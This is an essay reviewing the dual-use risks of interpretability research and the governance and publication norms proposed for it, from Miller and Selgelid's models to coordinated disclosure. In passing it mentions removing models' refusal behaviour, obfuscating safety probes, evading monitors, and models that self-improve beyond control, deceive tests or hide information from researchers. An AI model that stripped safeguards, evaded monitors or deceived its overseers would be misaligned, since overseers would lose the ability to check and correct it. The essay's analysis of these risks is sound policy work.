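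Neel Nanda, a mechanistic interpretability researcher, thought the field had so far had fairly little effect on capabilities or safety, mostly because its methods were not yet very good. He worried about findings that would directly help someone build a stronger model, but thought that worrying about every insight others might one day build on was too difficult and too paralysing. He expected successful interpretability research to benefit both safety and capabilities, and to be far better on balance than most capabilities work.

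Hobbhahn and Chan drew a less reassuring conclusion from the same record. If interpretability helps engineers for the same reason it helps safety researchers, its small effect on capabilities may only mean that it lags too far behind current models. Another contributor, Lucius, thought safety would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that performed about as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. He argued that anyone who understood models that well could probably improve them enormously, because engineers had found the current designs largely by guesswork.

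The historical record cannot settle this disagreement because it covers only the period when the methods were weak. Hobbhahn and Chan also expected a few findings to account for most of the effect, so a run of harmless papers is little evidence that the next major finding will be harmless. Goodfire's work gives some support to the view that better tools will be useful for both purposes, but it does not show which would benefit more.

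Some commenters on Wache's case study thought that capabilities would gain more than safety, since improving a model is easier than making it safe and far more people are working on it. One of them recommended concentrating on what models value, and worried about general discoveries such as a way to untangle the overlapping concepts inside a network. Another commenter replied that capabilities would not necessarily gain more, because one more way to improve a model may add very little if many already exist, while a single workable idea could be hugely valuable for a safety problem that nobody knows how to solve. This reasoning is valid, but the safety benefit depends on interpretability producing such an idea.

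### AI systems that interpret themselves

In the most dramatic version of this worry, a model improves itself without a human engineer. Mckernon and Shovelain imagine a model that can explain its own neurons and write code. It could look for whatever limits its performance, redesign itself, and repeat the process. If each round made the next one easier, the model might advance faster than people could understand or control it.

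Their main evidence is an experiment in which OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations of individual neurons in GPT-2. A typical explanation might be that a neuron responds to fractions. This is a long way from self-improvement, because GPT-4 was examining a much smaller and older model, and knowing that a neuron responds to fractions does not show how to make a model better at arithmetic. A short description may also be incomplete, since many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Goodfire's method is closer to self-improvement in that signals from inside a model help to train that same model, but people chose the fault and built the probe.

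A model could speed up AI development without understanding itself, by proposing changes, running experiments and keeping whatever worked, much as human engineers have done. Hobbhahn and Chan attribute most past advances to a mixture of broad insights and trial and error. Self-interpretation would matter if it made this trial and error much more efficient, but neither the neuron experiment nor the history of H3 shows that it would.

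Mckernon and Shovelain recommend research that explains AI to people over research that explains AI to other AI systems. They also consider it safer to study a model's values than its plans, because knowing how a model plans could help make it a better planner. The first distinction will be hard to maintain. A single model can contain far more features than people could examine by hand, so safety researchers who want a full picture will need AI systems to do much of that work.

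## Should researchers govern this work themselves, or should outsiders?

Interpretability teams usually decide for themselves what to do with a risky finding. This is self-governance, in which researchers, laboratories and scientific venues set their own limits. Under outside governance, bodies such as governments, regulators and public funders set the limits.

Biologists have debated this choice for much longer than AI researchers. In 2001, an Australian team trying to make an infectious contraceptive for mice reported that its altered mousepox virus had unexpectedly killed even vaccinated mice. This suggested that someone might make smallpox resistant to vaccination in a similar way. *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2007) uses cases like this to compare five ways to govern such research, from least to most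 restrictive.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether university research goes ahead | Who decides whether to publish | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual autonomy | The researcher | The researcher and the editor | None |
| Institutional control | A committee at the university | The researcher and the editor | Physical safety and security |
| Institutional and governmental control | A committee at the university | The researcher and the editor | Physical security, licences, training and staff checks |
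| Independent authority | The committee, but the authority can overrule it | The committee, but the authority can overrule it | The same, plus a legally binding code of conduct |
| Government control | The committee, but the government can overrule it | The committee, but the government can overrule it | Physical security, licences, training and staff checks |

Miller and Selgelid reject individual autonomy because it does nothing about the danger, and government control because it gives too little weight to academic freedom. They also reject purely institutional control because it lacks licences and compulsory training. They find no decisive reason to prefer one of the two remaining options over the other.

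### What each arrangement would mean for an interpretability team

Suppose a university team has found the part of several open-weight models that makes them cautious. Under individual autonomy, the team and its editors decide whether to publish, which is roughly how the field works today. Authors also assess the risks of their own work. *ScopeSAE* (2026), a paper on finding features in models, says that a checklist question about safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse does not apply, because it releases only research code. That answer is reasonable, but the question does not cover findings, so a team with a dangerous finding could give the same answer.

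Under institutional control, a committee would review a project before it began and could stop it. Conjecture, an AI safety company, has a policy of this general kind. Its staff mark every project as secret, private or public, and share secret projects only with selected people. The company expects some of its safety work to produce knowledge that could speed up the development of very capable AI, and the policy is meant to contain that knowledge. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* says the company published the rules partly to make itself accountable.

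A university committee would need to know which projects to examine. Miller and Selgelid list eleven kinds of experiment that raise concern, such as making a pathogen easier to transmit. Interpretability researchers have not agreed on such a list. Sharkey and colleagues still consider it an open question how to communicate results with the least risk of misuse.

The next arrangement adds licences, compulsory training and background checks. Licensing suits biology because dangerous work often requires pathogen samples or specialised equipment, but an interpretability team can download a model and rent the hardware. Miller and Selgelid also leave publication decisions to researchers and editors under this arrangement, so the team could still release its finding. This is a serious gap for interpretability, where most of the risk comes from what a team releases rather than from theft or laboratory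 accidents.

A university committee could refer difficult cases to an independent panel of scientists, security experts and ethicists with the power to forbid publication or allow it in part. Miller and Selgelid suggest distinguishing results that someone could misuse directly from those that would need much more research first. A tested way to weaken a model's safeguards would be in the first category. The work on induction heads would be in the second, because other people had to design and train new models before it improved anything. A panel that restricted only directly usable results would therefore prevent some misuse but hardly any capability externalities.

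Under government control, officials would make the final decisions. They have the best information about security threats, but Miller and Selgelid think governments tend to overvalue security and extend their own control. A government might also want research to go ahead in secret so it could use the results. Interpretability results could include better methods of steering models towards censorship.

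### The case for self-governance

Researchers are often the first people who can tell what an obscure result means. Miller and Selgelid write that the American Medical Association made this argument about medical research, and that a 2004 US National Research Council report recommended voluntary self-governance over government control of publication. An official who read about a match-and-copy operation in 2022 would have had little reason to expect it to influence the design of new language models. However, Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledge that even experts find such effects hard to foresee.

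The risks are also difficult to define in law. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* quotes a US advisory board's definition of worrying research, which covers work that people can reasonably expect to yield directly misusable knowledge. The paper observes that it is hard to know how someone might misuse knowledge without insight into their plans. The US government at least has a list of regulated pathogens, and scientists who work with them must screen their research. A law on interpretability research would first have to define the field, and Sharkey and colleagues include "What is interpretability?" among their open questions. A definition as broad as Potts's would cover almost any engineer who investigates why a model fails, but a narrow one might miss the designers of H3, who used an interpretability finding to build a language model.

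Rules could also burden safety work. If an authority waits until research is finished to decide whether it can be published, Miller and Selgelid expect scientists to avoid subjects where a ban is likely, even important ones. In interpretability, those subjects would probably include refusal, deception and the evasion of monitors, which safety researchers particularly need to understand. The rule would have little effect on a company engineer who uses the same methods to improve a product and publishes nothing.

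Governments also have reasons to want more of this research. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) notes that regulations increasingly require explanations of AI decisions, although researchers mostly cannot yet verify that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* urges the US government to invest in interpretability and arrange joint research between experts and public agencies.

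### The case against self-governance

Scientists who judge their own results have a conflict of interest. Academics need publications to get jobs and funding, and Hobbhahn and Chan count career benefits among the ordinary reasons to publish. Miller and Selgelid suggest that medals or money could compensate scientists who hold back a paper. Miller and Selgelid also suspect that scientists overvalue scientific progress and free inquiry relative to security.

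Companies have a different incentive, because interpretability could help them sell their models to more customers. Amodei notes that businesses avoid AI in some financial and safety-critical settings because they cannot set firm limits on its mistakes, and that the law may bar lenders from using a model whose mortgage decisions they cannot explain. A company that solved these problems might well keep its methods secret, which would limit misuse by outsiders but would not prevent a capability externality. Miller and Selgelid note that private research is generally not subject to the ethics committees that oversee universities.

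A good decision also requires more than technical expertise. The mousepox team could judge whether its technique might work on smallpox, but the danger also depended on whether terrorists could obtain smallpox, and details about that were classified. Similarly, an interpretability team can test whether a method weakens a model's safeguards, but it does not know how many criminals want such a method. AI companies and security agencies may know more about this.

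Self-governance also assumes that researchers will consider the consequences of their work. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Douglas, 2014) examines the view that scientists may make research decisions without morally appraising the likely uses of the knowledge they produce. If interpretability researchers took this view, someone else would have to appraise those uses.

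People who might be harmed, such as the targets of a scam, have no say in the decisions of laboratories or editorial boards. Miller and Selgelid argue that governments have a duty to protect the public from clear and present dangers, and that this can outweigh a scientist's freedom to publish. This argument is strongest for pandemics, which could kill millions. It would apply to an interpretability finding only if the finding made a comparable disaster substantially more likely, which nobody has shown for any finding.

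The dispute continues in biology. The German Ethics Council recommended legislation, while the national academy of sciences and the German Research Foundation preferred to have research ethics committees assess security risks (Salloch, 2018, *The dual use of research ethics committees*). Salloch argues that professional self-governance falls short.

### Ten teams with the same result

Even careful and unselfish researchers can reach a bad outcome together if any one of them can publish alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show how this happens. Suppose that ten teams hold the same result, that publishing it would do more harm than good, and that each team independently has a 10 per cent chance of getting this wrong and publishing. Each team holds back with probability 0.9, so the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰,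 or about 35 per cent. The chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or about 65 per cent.

The most optimistic team in effect decides for everyone.

This calculation assumes that the teams' mistakes are unrelated. Interpretability researchers read the same papers and discuss one another's work, so their mistakes probably overlap. If all ten teams always reached the same verdict, the chance of a wrongful release would be only 10 per cent. Suppose instead that one harmful result in five looks harmless. Each team independently has an even chance of publishing such a result, and no team publishes the other harmful results. Each team still makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one publishes is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰), or about 20 per cent.

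A shared rule can reduce the risk further, but it may also block the release of useful results. In the table below, mistakes are again independent, and each team also has an assumed 10 per cent chance of wrongly opposing the release of a beneficial result.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful result comes out | Chance that a beneficial result stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Each team decides alone | 65% | Almost zero |
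| One agreed team decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| At least six teams must approve | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| All ten teams must approve | Almost zero | 65% |

Giving every team a veto reverses the problem, because the most pessimistic team then decides. Voting looks far better, but only because the teams judge independently. In the example where one harmful result in five looks harmless, a vote would approve about 7.5 per cent of harmful results. A field whose members think alike would therefore gain more from adding outsiders with different information to the vote than from adding more of its own researchers.

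Researchers can lower the risk without voting or even talking to one another if each demands stronger evidence before publishing. In a model by Bostrom and colleagues, each person estimates an action's value with a random error. On their assumptions, a person deciding alone should act if the estimate is above zero. With two people deciding, the threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations of the error, and with four it rises to 1. To set its own threshold this way, an interpretability team would have to guess how many others had the same result.

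Scientists have also agreed on shared rules without waiting for a law. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, to discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. Bostrom and colleagues warn that national laws can leave the same problem between countries, because the government with the most favourable view of a risky activity is the most likely to allow it. The calculation therefore supports coordination, which researchers could organise themselves, rather than government control specifically.

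Researchers who coordinate must also decide who should have a say. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone an action would affect, but note that the people able to take the action are easier to identify. They also accept that lone dissenters have sometimes been right, as Daniel Ellsberg may have been when he leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. In interpretability, if ten teams have already found something, an eleventh probably will soon, and it may not follow the rule the others agreed on. Agreement among the ten would give defenders more time but would not keep the result secret permanently.

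### Where researchers stand

The researchers who have written most directly about this problem would all leave decisions with researchers, but they disagree about how much to keep secret.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most willing to keep findings private. He supports interpretability research and doubts that it is close to producing large capability gains. But he expects that if the field succeeds, researchers will come across such gains before they make AI safe, and will need to be working privately by then. He would like researchers from different organisations to form a network, share their findings within it and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He considers privacy much more urgent for explicit capabilities research.

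Hobbhahn and Chan favour deciding case by case. They recommend differential publishing, in which a team shows work that could greatly advance AI capabilities to a few trusted readers first, and publishes low-risk work widely. Nanda is more opposed to secrecy. He thinks which projects researchers choose matters more than who sees the results, because research that would be harmful to publish is usually not worth doing. He would rely mainly on the field's culture, and wants researchers to admire understanding more than higher performance.

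Casper also suggests that researchers often avoid work that is too risky to publish. He wants anyone who does take it on to have no stake in the possible profits. A company that pays its researchers partly in shares would find this condition difficult to meet. Casper also questions whether interpretability is the right category for special rules, since basic research on machine learning can carry the same risk.

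Barez and colleagues favor responsible practice over restrictions on interpretability research. They compare the research to red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, because both help attackers as well as defenders. They suggest that developers test their safeguards against adversaries who know exactly how the safeguards work. Publication would matter less if safeguards could pass that test, but the obfuscation experiments on probes suggest that some cannot.

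Much of this disagreement concerns the future. Soares and Nanda agree that interpretability has achieved little so far and could become far more useful. Soares concludes that researchers should prepare to share less, whereas Nanda worries more that secrecy would stop the field from becoming good enough to help. They could both support open publication now and still disagree about whether to publish the first finding that offers a large capability gain.

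Nobody appears to have proposed outside regulation of interpretability research itself. Existing proposals would either regulate AI more generally or have governments support interpretability. The lack of such proposals does not show that outside regulation would be a mistake, because most people who have studied the question closely work in or near the field it would regulate.

### Does interpretability favour defenders?

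The case for publishing freely is much stronger if interpretability helps safety more than it helps anything else. Hobbhahn argued in *The defender's advantage of interpretability* (2022) that it usually does, using a comparison with biosecurity. Making a virus more dangerous to study it favours attackers, because the dangerous virus then exists whether or not anyone develops a vaccine. Developing a vaccine against a whole family of viruses favours defenders, because it does not require a new virus. Hobbhahn thought most interpretability tools were more like the vaccine, although his main concern was capability gains rather than misuse by criminals.

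He reasoned that a tool for understanding models helps safety researchers immediately, for instance if they learn from it that they should turn a model off, while an engineer would still have to work out how to improve the model. Goodfire's use of a probe to train a model suggests that this difference is smaller. Bereska and Gavves give another example, the logit lens, which reads a model's provisional answer partway through its layers and has inspired ways to make models more efficient.

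Hobbhahn also expected general methods, such as the study of circuits, to favour defenders more clearly than a detailed account of one phenomenon would. But the study of circuits also produced the work on induction heads, and the finding about refusal could be misused because it was so general. Hobbhahn and Chan later wrote that more fundamental insights carry greater risks. General tools for inspecting models might still favour safety even if general theories of how models work do not, but research on circuits can produce both.

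Other parts of Hobbhahn's argument have held up better. Interpretability researchers can study small models and do not have to build or release more capable ones. This makes the research itself safer, although it does not reduce the risk from publishing the results. Hobbhahn also thought that interpretability was close to necessary for safety but not for capabilities, because engineers can keep whatever improves performance without understanding why. The point about engineers still seems right, but Nanda now gives interpretability a smaller role in safety. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, he calls it one of several reasonable methods and says that monitoring a model's written reasoning looks like an easier gain.

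Hobbhahn did not claim that every finding favoured defenders. He thought Nanda's analysis of grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after memorising its training examples, had some chance of eventually improving capabilities, but he still considered publication the right decision. Nanda replied that the work concerned toy models far from the state of the art, and that any effect on capabilities would be indirect and hard to predict.

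Any advantage defenders have against misuse is mostly limited to closed models, because attackers have the same access to open weights. Barez and colleagues suggest that sufficiently capable models might themselves learn from published methods how to hide information from researchers, which would make some tools less useful as descriptions of them spread.

### What any arrangement must answer

Any arrangement has to specify whom it binds. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a law on advanced AI should target large developers rather than particular models or uses. Applied to interpretability, such a law could cover a team inside a large AI company but miss an independent researcher who made the same discovery. A university rule would miss the company team.

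Whoever governs the work also has to decide whether to act before release. Punishment after release can only discourage the next person. Approving projects at the start would not be enough either, because neither the mousepox team nor Anthropic's induction heads team set out to produce the result that later caused concern. Reviewers would also have to look at finished findings, and the author would have to recognise that a finding needed review.

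Somebody has to judge a finding's potential for misuse. Interpretability researchers understand the method, AI companies see some of the misuse, and security agencies know about some of the people who might attempt more of it. Each group has an interest in the outcome, and none has all the relevant information. A mixed panel could pool what they know, but its members would need to see the finding, and each additional reader could leak it.

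Whoever governs this research has to consider the safety work that their rules would delay. A short delay before publication might let a developer fix a closed model before attackers learn of the weakness. But a long review of every paper on refusal would slow the people trying to make refusal harder to remove, while anyone who ignored the rule could keep altering models.

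## What publication norms have been proposed, and do they work?

A team with a worrying interpretability result can publish it, withhold it, show a draft to a few colleagues, wait for a developer to fix a problem, or describe the finding without releasing the code. A publication norm is a shared expectation about which option to choose and when. Researchers have proposed three voluntary norms for interpretability: differential publishing, a closed network and coordinated disclosure. Differential publishing and the closed network mainly guard against capability externalities, while coordinated disclosure guards against misuse.

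### Differential publishing

Hobbhahn and Chan want teams to match the audience for a result to its risk. They describe four audiences, from the smallest to the largest:

- A few trusted people who receive a private document and agree to keep it confidential. This circle usually leaves out newcomers to the field.
- Readers of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites for discussing AI safety. Anyone can read them, but they probably have a higher share of readers who care about safety than any other public venue.
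- Readers of a public preprint server, where academics post papers before peer review. Academics rarely count a blog post as research, so a team that wants academic recognition has to go at least this far.
- The audience of a major conference, which is the widest and most mixed.

Work shared with one of these audiences can spread to the others. Nanda's work on grokking spread among academics after he described it in a popular Twitter thread. A team that posts on a forum may therefore reach as many readers as a conference paper would, even if it did not choose to.

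Hobbhahn and Chan offer five rules for publication decisions. They say researchers should be cautious by default, because nobody can unpublish a result. Researchers should also decide which readers the work needs to reach, since most of the direct safety benefit comes from a small community working on similar problems. They should weigh the benefit against the risk for each type of finding, and ask someone more senior if in doubt. People doing a first project without a mentor shouldn't worry much, because such a project is very unlikely to be dangerous.

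One proposal ranks types of findings by how risky they are to publish. Further evidence for something already known, such as another circuit, carries very little risk. Probing and other detection methods carry somewhat more. Basic insights into how networks work carry the most, because they could lead to new architectures or training methods.

This ranking is easy to apply, but it measures only how much a finding might advance capabilities. A description of how to get past a company's monitor would rank low because it would not help anyone build a stronger model, but it would be very useful to an attacker. Hobbhahn and Chan discuss two other reasons for caution, though they consider both much less important than capability gains. First, if researchers publish all their tests for deception, a developer could train a model until it passes them, and the model might still deceive people in ways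 that nobody had thought to test. Researchers should therefore keep some tests in reserve. Second, future models may read about the methods people use to check them, and filters on what models read will not catch everything.

The contributors to their post would apply the norm very differently. One, identified only as Richard, would publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work. Nanda would ask whether a result directly helps a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. This test is narrower than Hobbhahn and Chan's and would allow most basic science to be published.

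### A closed network

Soares's proposed network goes further, because it would close off the whole research community instead of restricting individual results. In Hobbhahn and Chan's post, he describes it as what he would create if he had magic powers of coordination. Members would share nothing with the outside world, and they would promise not to advance capabilities until humanity understood intelligence well enough to use the knowledge wisely. He does not say how anyone would recognise when this had happened.

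Few practical arrangements exist for sharing research privately. Lucius, the contributor who expected deep understanding to bring massive capability gains, points out that researchers at different organisations have few secure ways to talk to one another. He suggests confidentiality agreements and vetting, or at least promises that are morally if not legally binding. He wants researchers to set these up early, because doing it later could take up time when it matters most. A commenter on the post imagined a private preprint server on which authors choose their readers, with legal documents forbidding use of the work for capabilities. When another participant asked how this would work beyond a single organisation and whether anyone had tried it, the commenter conceded that, for lack of better ideas, they mostly meant keeping work within one research group.

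*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues of how other fields share sensitive information, describes the Traffic Light Protocol, a simple tool from computer security. A sender marks information red if the recipient may share it with nobody, amber if they may share it only with people who need it, green if they may share it with close and trusted contacts, and white if they may share it with anyone. Interpretability researchers could adopt these labels immediately, but the labels would not stop a dishonest recipient from sharing the information more widely.

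The promise about capabilities is harder to keep than a promise of silence. An engineer who has learned why a design fails cannot forget it when choosing the next design, and may not notice the influence. Members who later join an AI company would take the knowledge with them. Members of the network would also give up public credit for their discoveries. Wasil and colleagues propose storing unpublished findings in private repositories that record the date, which would at least let researchers prove later that they made a discovery first.

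### Coordinated disclosure

Barez and colleagues advise letting a developer fix a deployed model before publicly describing its failures, as is normal practice in computer security. Their example is a paper that identifies the circuit behind a model's refusals. Such a paper could help attackers with access to the model write requests that do not activate the circuit.

Barez and colleagues set no deadline in their recommendation and do not discuss what a researcher should do if the developer ignores the warning. Without a deadline, a company embarrassed by a finding could delay publication indefinitely.

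A researcher also has to know whom to warn. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and other groups, considers this the main difficulty in applying coordinated disclosure to AI. Its example is a new way to make realistic fake video, which exploits a weakness in human eyesight that no company can repair. The discoverer could warn people who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to be one of them. Checking such claims takes effort and invites complaints about gatekeeping. Even asking around for the right person may reveal that the technique exists.

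Interpretability falls between these cases. A researcher who finds a weakness in one company's monitor can report it to that company, but the 2024 finding about refusal had no obvious recipient because it applied to many developers' models at once.

### Three results, three norms

The norms lead to different decisions about the same result.

| Result | Differential publishing | Closed network | Coordinated disclosure |
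|---|---|---|---|
| Another circuit in a small model | Publish widely | Share with members only | No developer to warn |
| A basic finding about how networks store concepts | Show to trusted readers first | Share with members only | No flaw to fix |
| A weakness in a deployed safeguard | Unclear, because the ranking is about capabilities | Share with members, who may not include the developer | Warn the developer, then publish after a fix |

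Publishing the circuit is an easy decision because newcomers can learn from it and check it, and hardly anyone could use it to build a better model. A network that kept such results private would give up a lot for very little safety. Soares doubts that current work is close to large capability gains, so he would have little reason to insist on secrecy here.

Basic findings are a much harder case. Hobbhahn and Chan give the example of a breakthrough on superposition, the overlapping storage of concepts that makes networks difficult to read. It could make a language model's computation much easier to follow, but it could also lead to a transformer design that needs a tenth of the computing power. They think the risk depends on the form of the solution, because a method for separating the concepts is less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into transformers that reveals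 the concepts everywhere in the network. Nanda considers superposition one of the biggest open problems in the field and thinks work on it is well worth the side effects on capabilities.

Hobbhahn and Chan add a reason for release. If AI is going to improve anyway, it may be better for the improvements to come from understanding models than from scale and trial and error, because the resulting models might be easier to inspect. But they doubt this advantage would last, since engineers would soon modify the new designs in ways that made them harder to interpret. Two careful teams could accept all these points and still make opposite decisions about release. The trusted readers can improve the judgement, but they have no fixed rule for making it either.

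Coordinated disclosure is the best of the three for the weakness in a safeguard if the model is closed, because the developer can change the safeguard for every customer at once before the public learns of the weakness. With an open-weight model, the same procedure protects only people who download the corrected version, and an attacker has no reason to do so.

### When does publishing help attackers?

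Ranking results by their effect on capabilities leaves out misuse. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) provides a more suitable framework for that. The paper, which covers AI research in general, sets out what determines whether a publication is more useful to people who want to cause harm or to people who want to prevent it.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or heard it from one another anyway, and on whether they can use it. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money and further expertise. Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers, as when people learn from a detector's design how to avoid it.

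Defenders likewise benefit only if they did not already know about the problem and can act on the information. Publication then helps if it draws more people into looking for a solution, if a good solution exists, and if that solution can reach everyone who needs it. A website's owner can fix the site for all its visitors at once, but a change that millions of people must each make spreads slowly, if at all.

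Researchers often argue that publishing does no harm because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument when deciding whether to publish, and ask what they would want the whole field to do. Their advice addresses the same problem as the calculation for ten teams. If every team publishes because it expects another team to, the result comes out even when all of them would prefer that it didn't.

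Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves, a range of capability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone." Refusal removal is a good example, since it mattered most to people who could not easily retrain a model.

Who benefits also depends on what a team releases. A scientific idea helps skilled readers who could not quite have developed it alone. Code helps less skilled people, and trained weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. A team could therefore publish an idea and withhold the code, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn that this often prompts others to write the missing tools.

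### Why software is an imperfect model

Many of the arguments in the debate about openness in AI come from computer security, where disclosure often helps defenders. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, it helps there because programmers can usually write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Software flaws are also plentiful and fairly easy to find, so attackers may well know about a flaw before it is disclosed.

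Many misuses of AI lack these features because they exploit ordinary social behaviour. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that can't be patched like a software flaw. Software might detect the fake, but it could require monitoring private calls and could flag innocent ones, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

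This objection is weaker for interpretability because the developer of a closed model can replace a safeguard inside it centrally, much as a software company can patch its code. However, the repair is less dependable than correcting a faulty line of code, because retraining a model may leave the underlying weakness in place.

Open-weight models are more like locks, because a flaw can't be fixed by sending out an update. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He said that no simple and completely effective countermeasure existed short of replacing the master-key system, which owners would have had to do building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he was following the norm in computer security, where researchers routinely published flaws.

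Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only deliberate harm. It leaves out the wider benefits of open science and harms from the spread of technology, such as unemployment or military instability. The framework therefore helps a research team decide whether to publish a weakness in a safeguard, but it is a poor guide for a finding about how networks store concepts. The team also needs some version of Hobbhahn and Chan's ranking.

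### General norms for AI papers

Most of the norms that interpretability researchers encounter apply to all AI research. The best-known proposals are in the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which makes six recommendations to three groups.

| Group | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Report more information in papers; make discussion of consequences normal |
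| Research leaders | Review possible consequences earlier; commend people who identify harms |
| Conferences and journals | Have peer reviewers assess how well authors discuss consequences; set up a separate review for risky papers |

The extra information covers a paper's contribution, the researchers' reasons for doing the work, what might follow from it, and the computing power it took. Computing power is partly a measure of risk, since it indicates what a malicious group would need to repeat the work. It could be a useful warning sign for interpretability research. Refusal removal takes no training run, so an honest report of the computing power it used would have shown how many people could do it.

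The Partnership suggests making the depth of discussion proportional to a paper's scientific contribution. A small advance might need only a sentence citing an earlier discussion, while a breakthrough needs much more. Under this rule, a basic finding would get more discussion than a description of another circuit, which fits the priority Hobbhahn and Chan give to basic findings. But scientific importance is a poor measure of the potential for misuse. The program that automated refusal removal added little to science but led to many more uncensored models. The Partnership recognises that a small improvement can push a harmful technology past a tipping point, and leaves such cases to the separate review.

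Under the Partnership on AI's proposal, peer reviewers would judge only whether researchers had thought about the consequences of their work. A separate process would decide whether a paper was too dangerous to publish or should be delayed. The Partnership hopes that such decisions will be rare if research leaders raise concerns while a project can still change direction. Early review would still miss findings that a team did not set out to make.

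### What conference review has achieved

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to include a statement on the wider effects of their work. It also let reviewers send worrying papers to ethics specialists. The next year it replaced the statement with a checklist on which authors say whether they have discussed possible harms, including malicious use. Other large conferences adopted similar measures.

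These reviews stopped very few papers. Shevlane's dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, reports that 13 papers went through ethics review in 2020 and that the conference rejected four on ethical grounds. In 2021 the conference recruited 105 ethics reviewers, accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made changes, and rejected one.

The changes were mostly to the wording. One of the eight papers described a way to identify people from their style of play in chess, and implied that the method would work on other behaviour, such as writing. The conference accepted it after the authors added an ethics section that presented chess as a harmless setting for studying the risks. In another case, a reviewer objected that a paper on controlling the text produced by language models was too optimistic about preventing misuse. The authors added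 the reviewer's phrase "extremely complex socio-technical problem" but left the method unchanged, and the conference accepted the paper.

Shevlane argues that the process teaches researchers to reflect but does little to stop dangerous technology from spreading. The organisers of the 2021 review largely agreed, describing its purpose as educational. It is uncertain whether researchers have learned much from it. One researcher who answered a survey about the 2020 statements complained that writing one was like writing fiction.

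Conferences judge papers one at a time, which is part of the problem. Most papers add a small improvement to a shared stock of methods, and their effects depend on what other people later combine them with. Shevlane's example is backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. A 1986 paper introduced it for neural networks, decades before there was enough computing power to show its importance. An ethics reviewer at the time could not have written anything useful about its role in chatbots. The induction heads paper raises the same difficulty on a shorter timescale.

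Conferences also have little power to withhold findings. Authors commonly post their papers on preprint servers during review, and conferences tolerate this, so a result may already be public by the time an ethics reviewer objects.

Interpretability papers differ in how they answer questions about harm. *ScopeSAE* marked the question about safeguards as not applicable, while *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* named dual use as its main negative impact. Two papers are too few to show what is typical, but in both cases the authors decided how much to say.

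### Has withholding worked in other fields?

Scientists have tried to keep dangerous results quiet, with mixed success. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb, and persuaded colleagues to hold back their experiments on nuclear fission. The plan was to send each paper to the journal *Physical Review*, which would record the date it arrived and publish it later, so that nobody lost credit. Shevlane recounts that the plan failed when a French team published the key result in *Nature*. The dated repositories that Wasil and colleagues propose would protect credit in much the same way, and would be just as vulnerable to one group that declined to take part.

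OpenAI's experience with its language model GPT-2 was similar. In 2019 the company released a small version and held back larger ones because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released the larger versions over nine months while it watched for misuse. Meanwhile, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that holding back a model was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe caution against judging a delay by whether it stops the most capable attackers, since it may still stop people with less skill or computing power. But once someone publishes a copy, those people can use it instead of building their own.

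Biologists have had more success when they withheld a specific detail. Wasil and colleagues describe scientists who discovered a new strain of a highly lethal nerve toxin, published the discovery without the genetic sequence, and shared the sequence with colleagues who could develop an antitoxin. In 2011, after researchers made a dangerous bird flu virus transmissible through the air between mammals, a US advisory board similarly recommended that they remove critical details of the method from their paper. Leading researchers paused such work for about a year while officials and scientists developed new safety standards, and *Science* eventually published the paper. The board had no power to forbid publication, and some scientists have said they would have ignored its advice.

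Cryptography is a closer parallel to interpretability because its results are also mathematical ideas that anyone can copy. In 1980 the director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, wrote to the National Science Foundation about research proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of a widely used encryption method. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the NSA had concluded that openly publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security. The agency suggested that the two researchers seek NSA support instead.

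Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* reports that the NSA then asked for, and received, an agreement that it could also review articles on cryptography before publication. The arrangement was voluntary, but relations with academics remained tense. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists the NSA's review of material for open meetings among the practices that had caused conflict with them.

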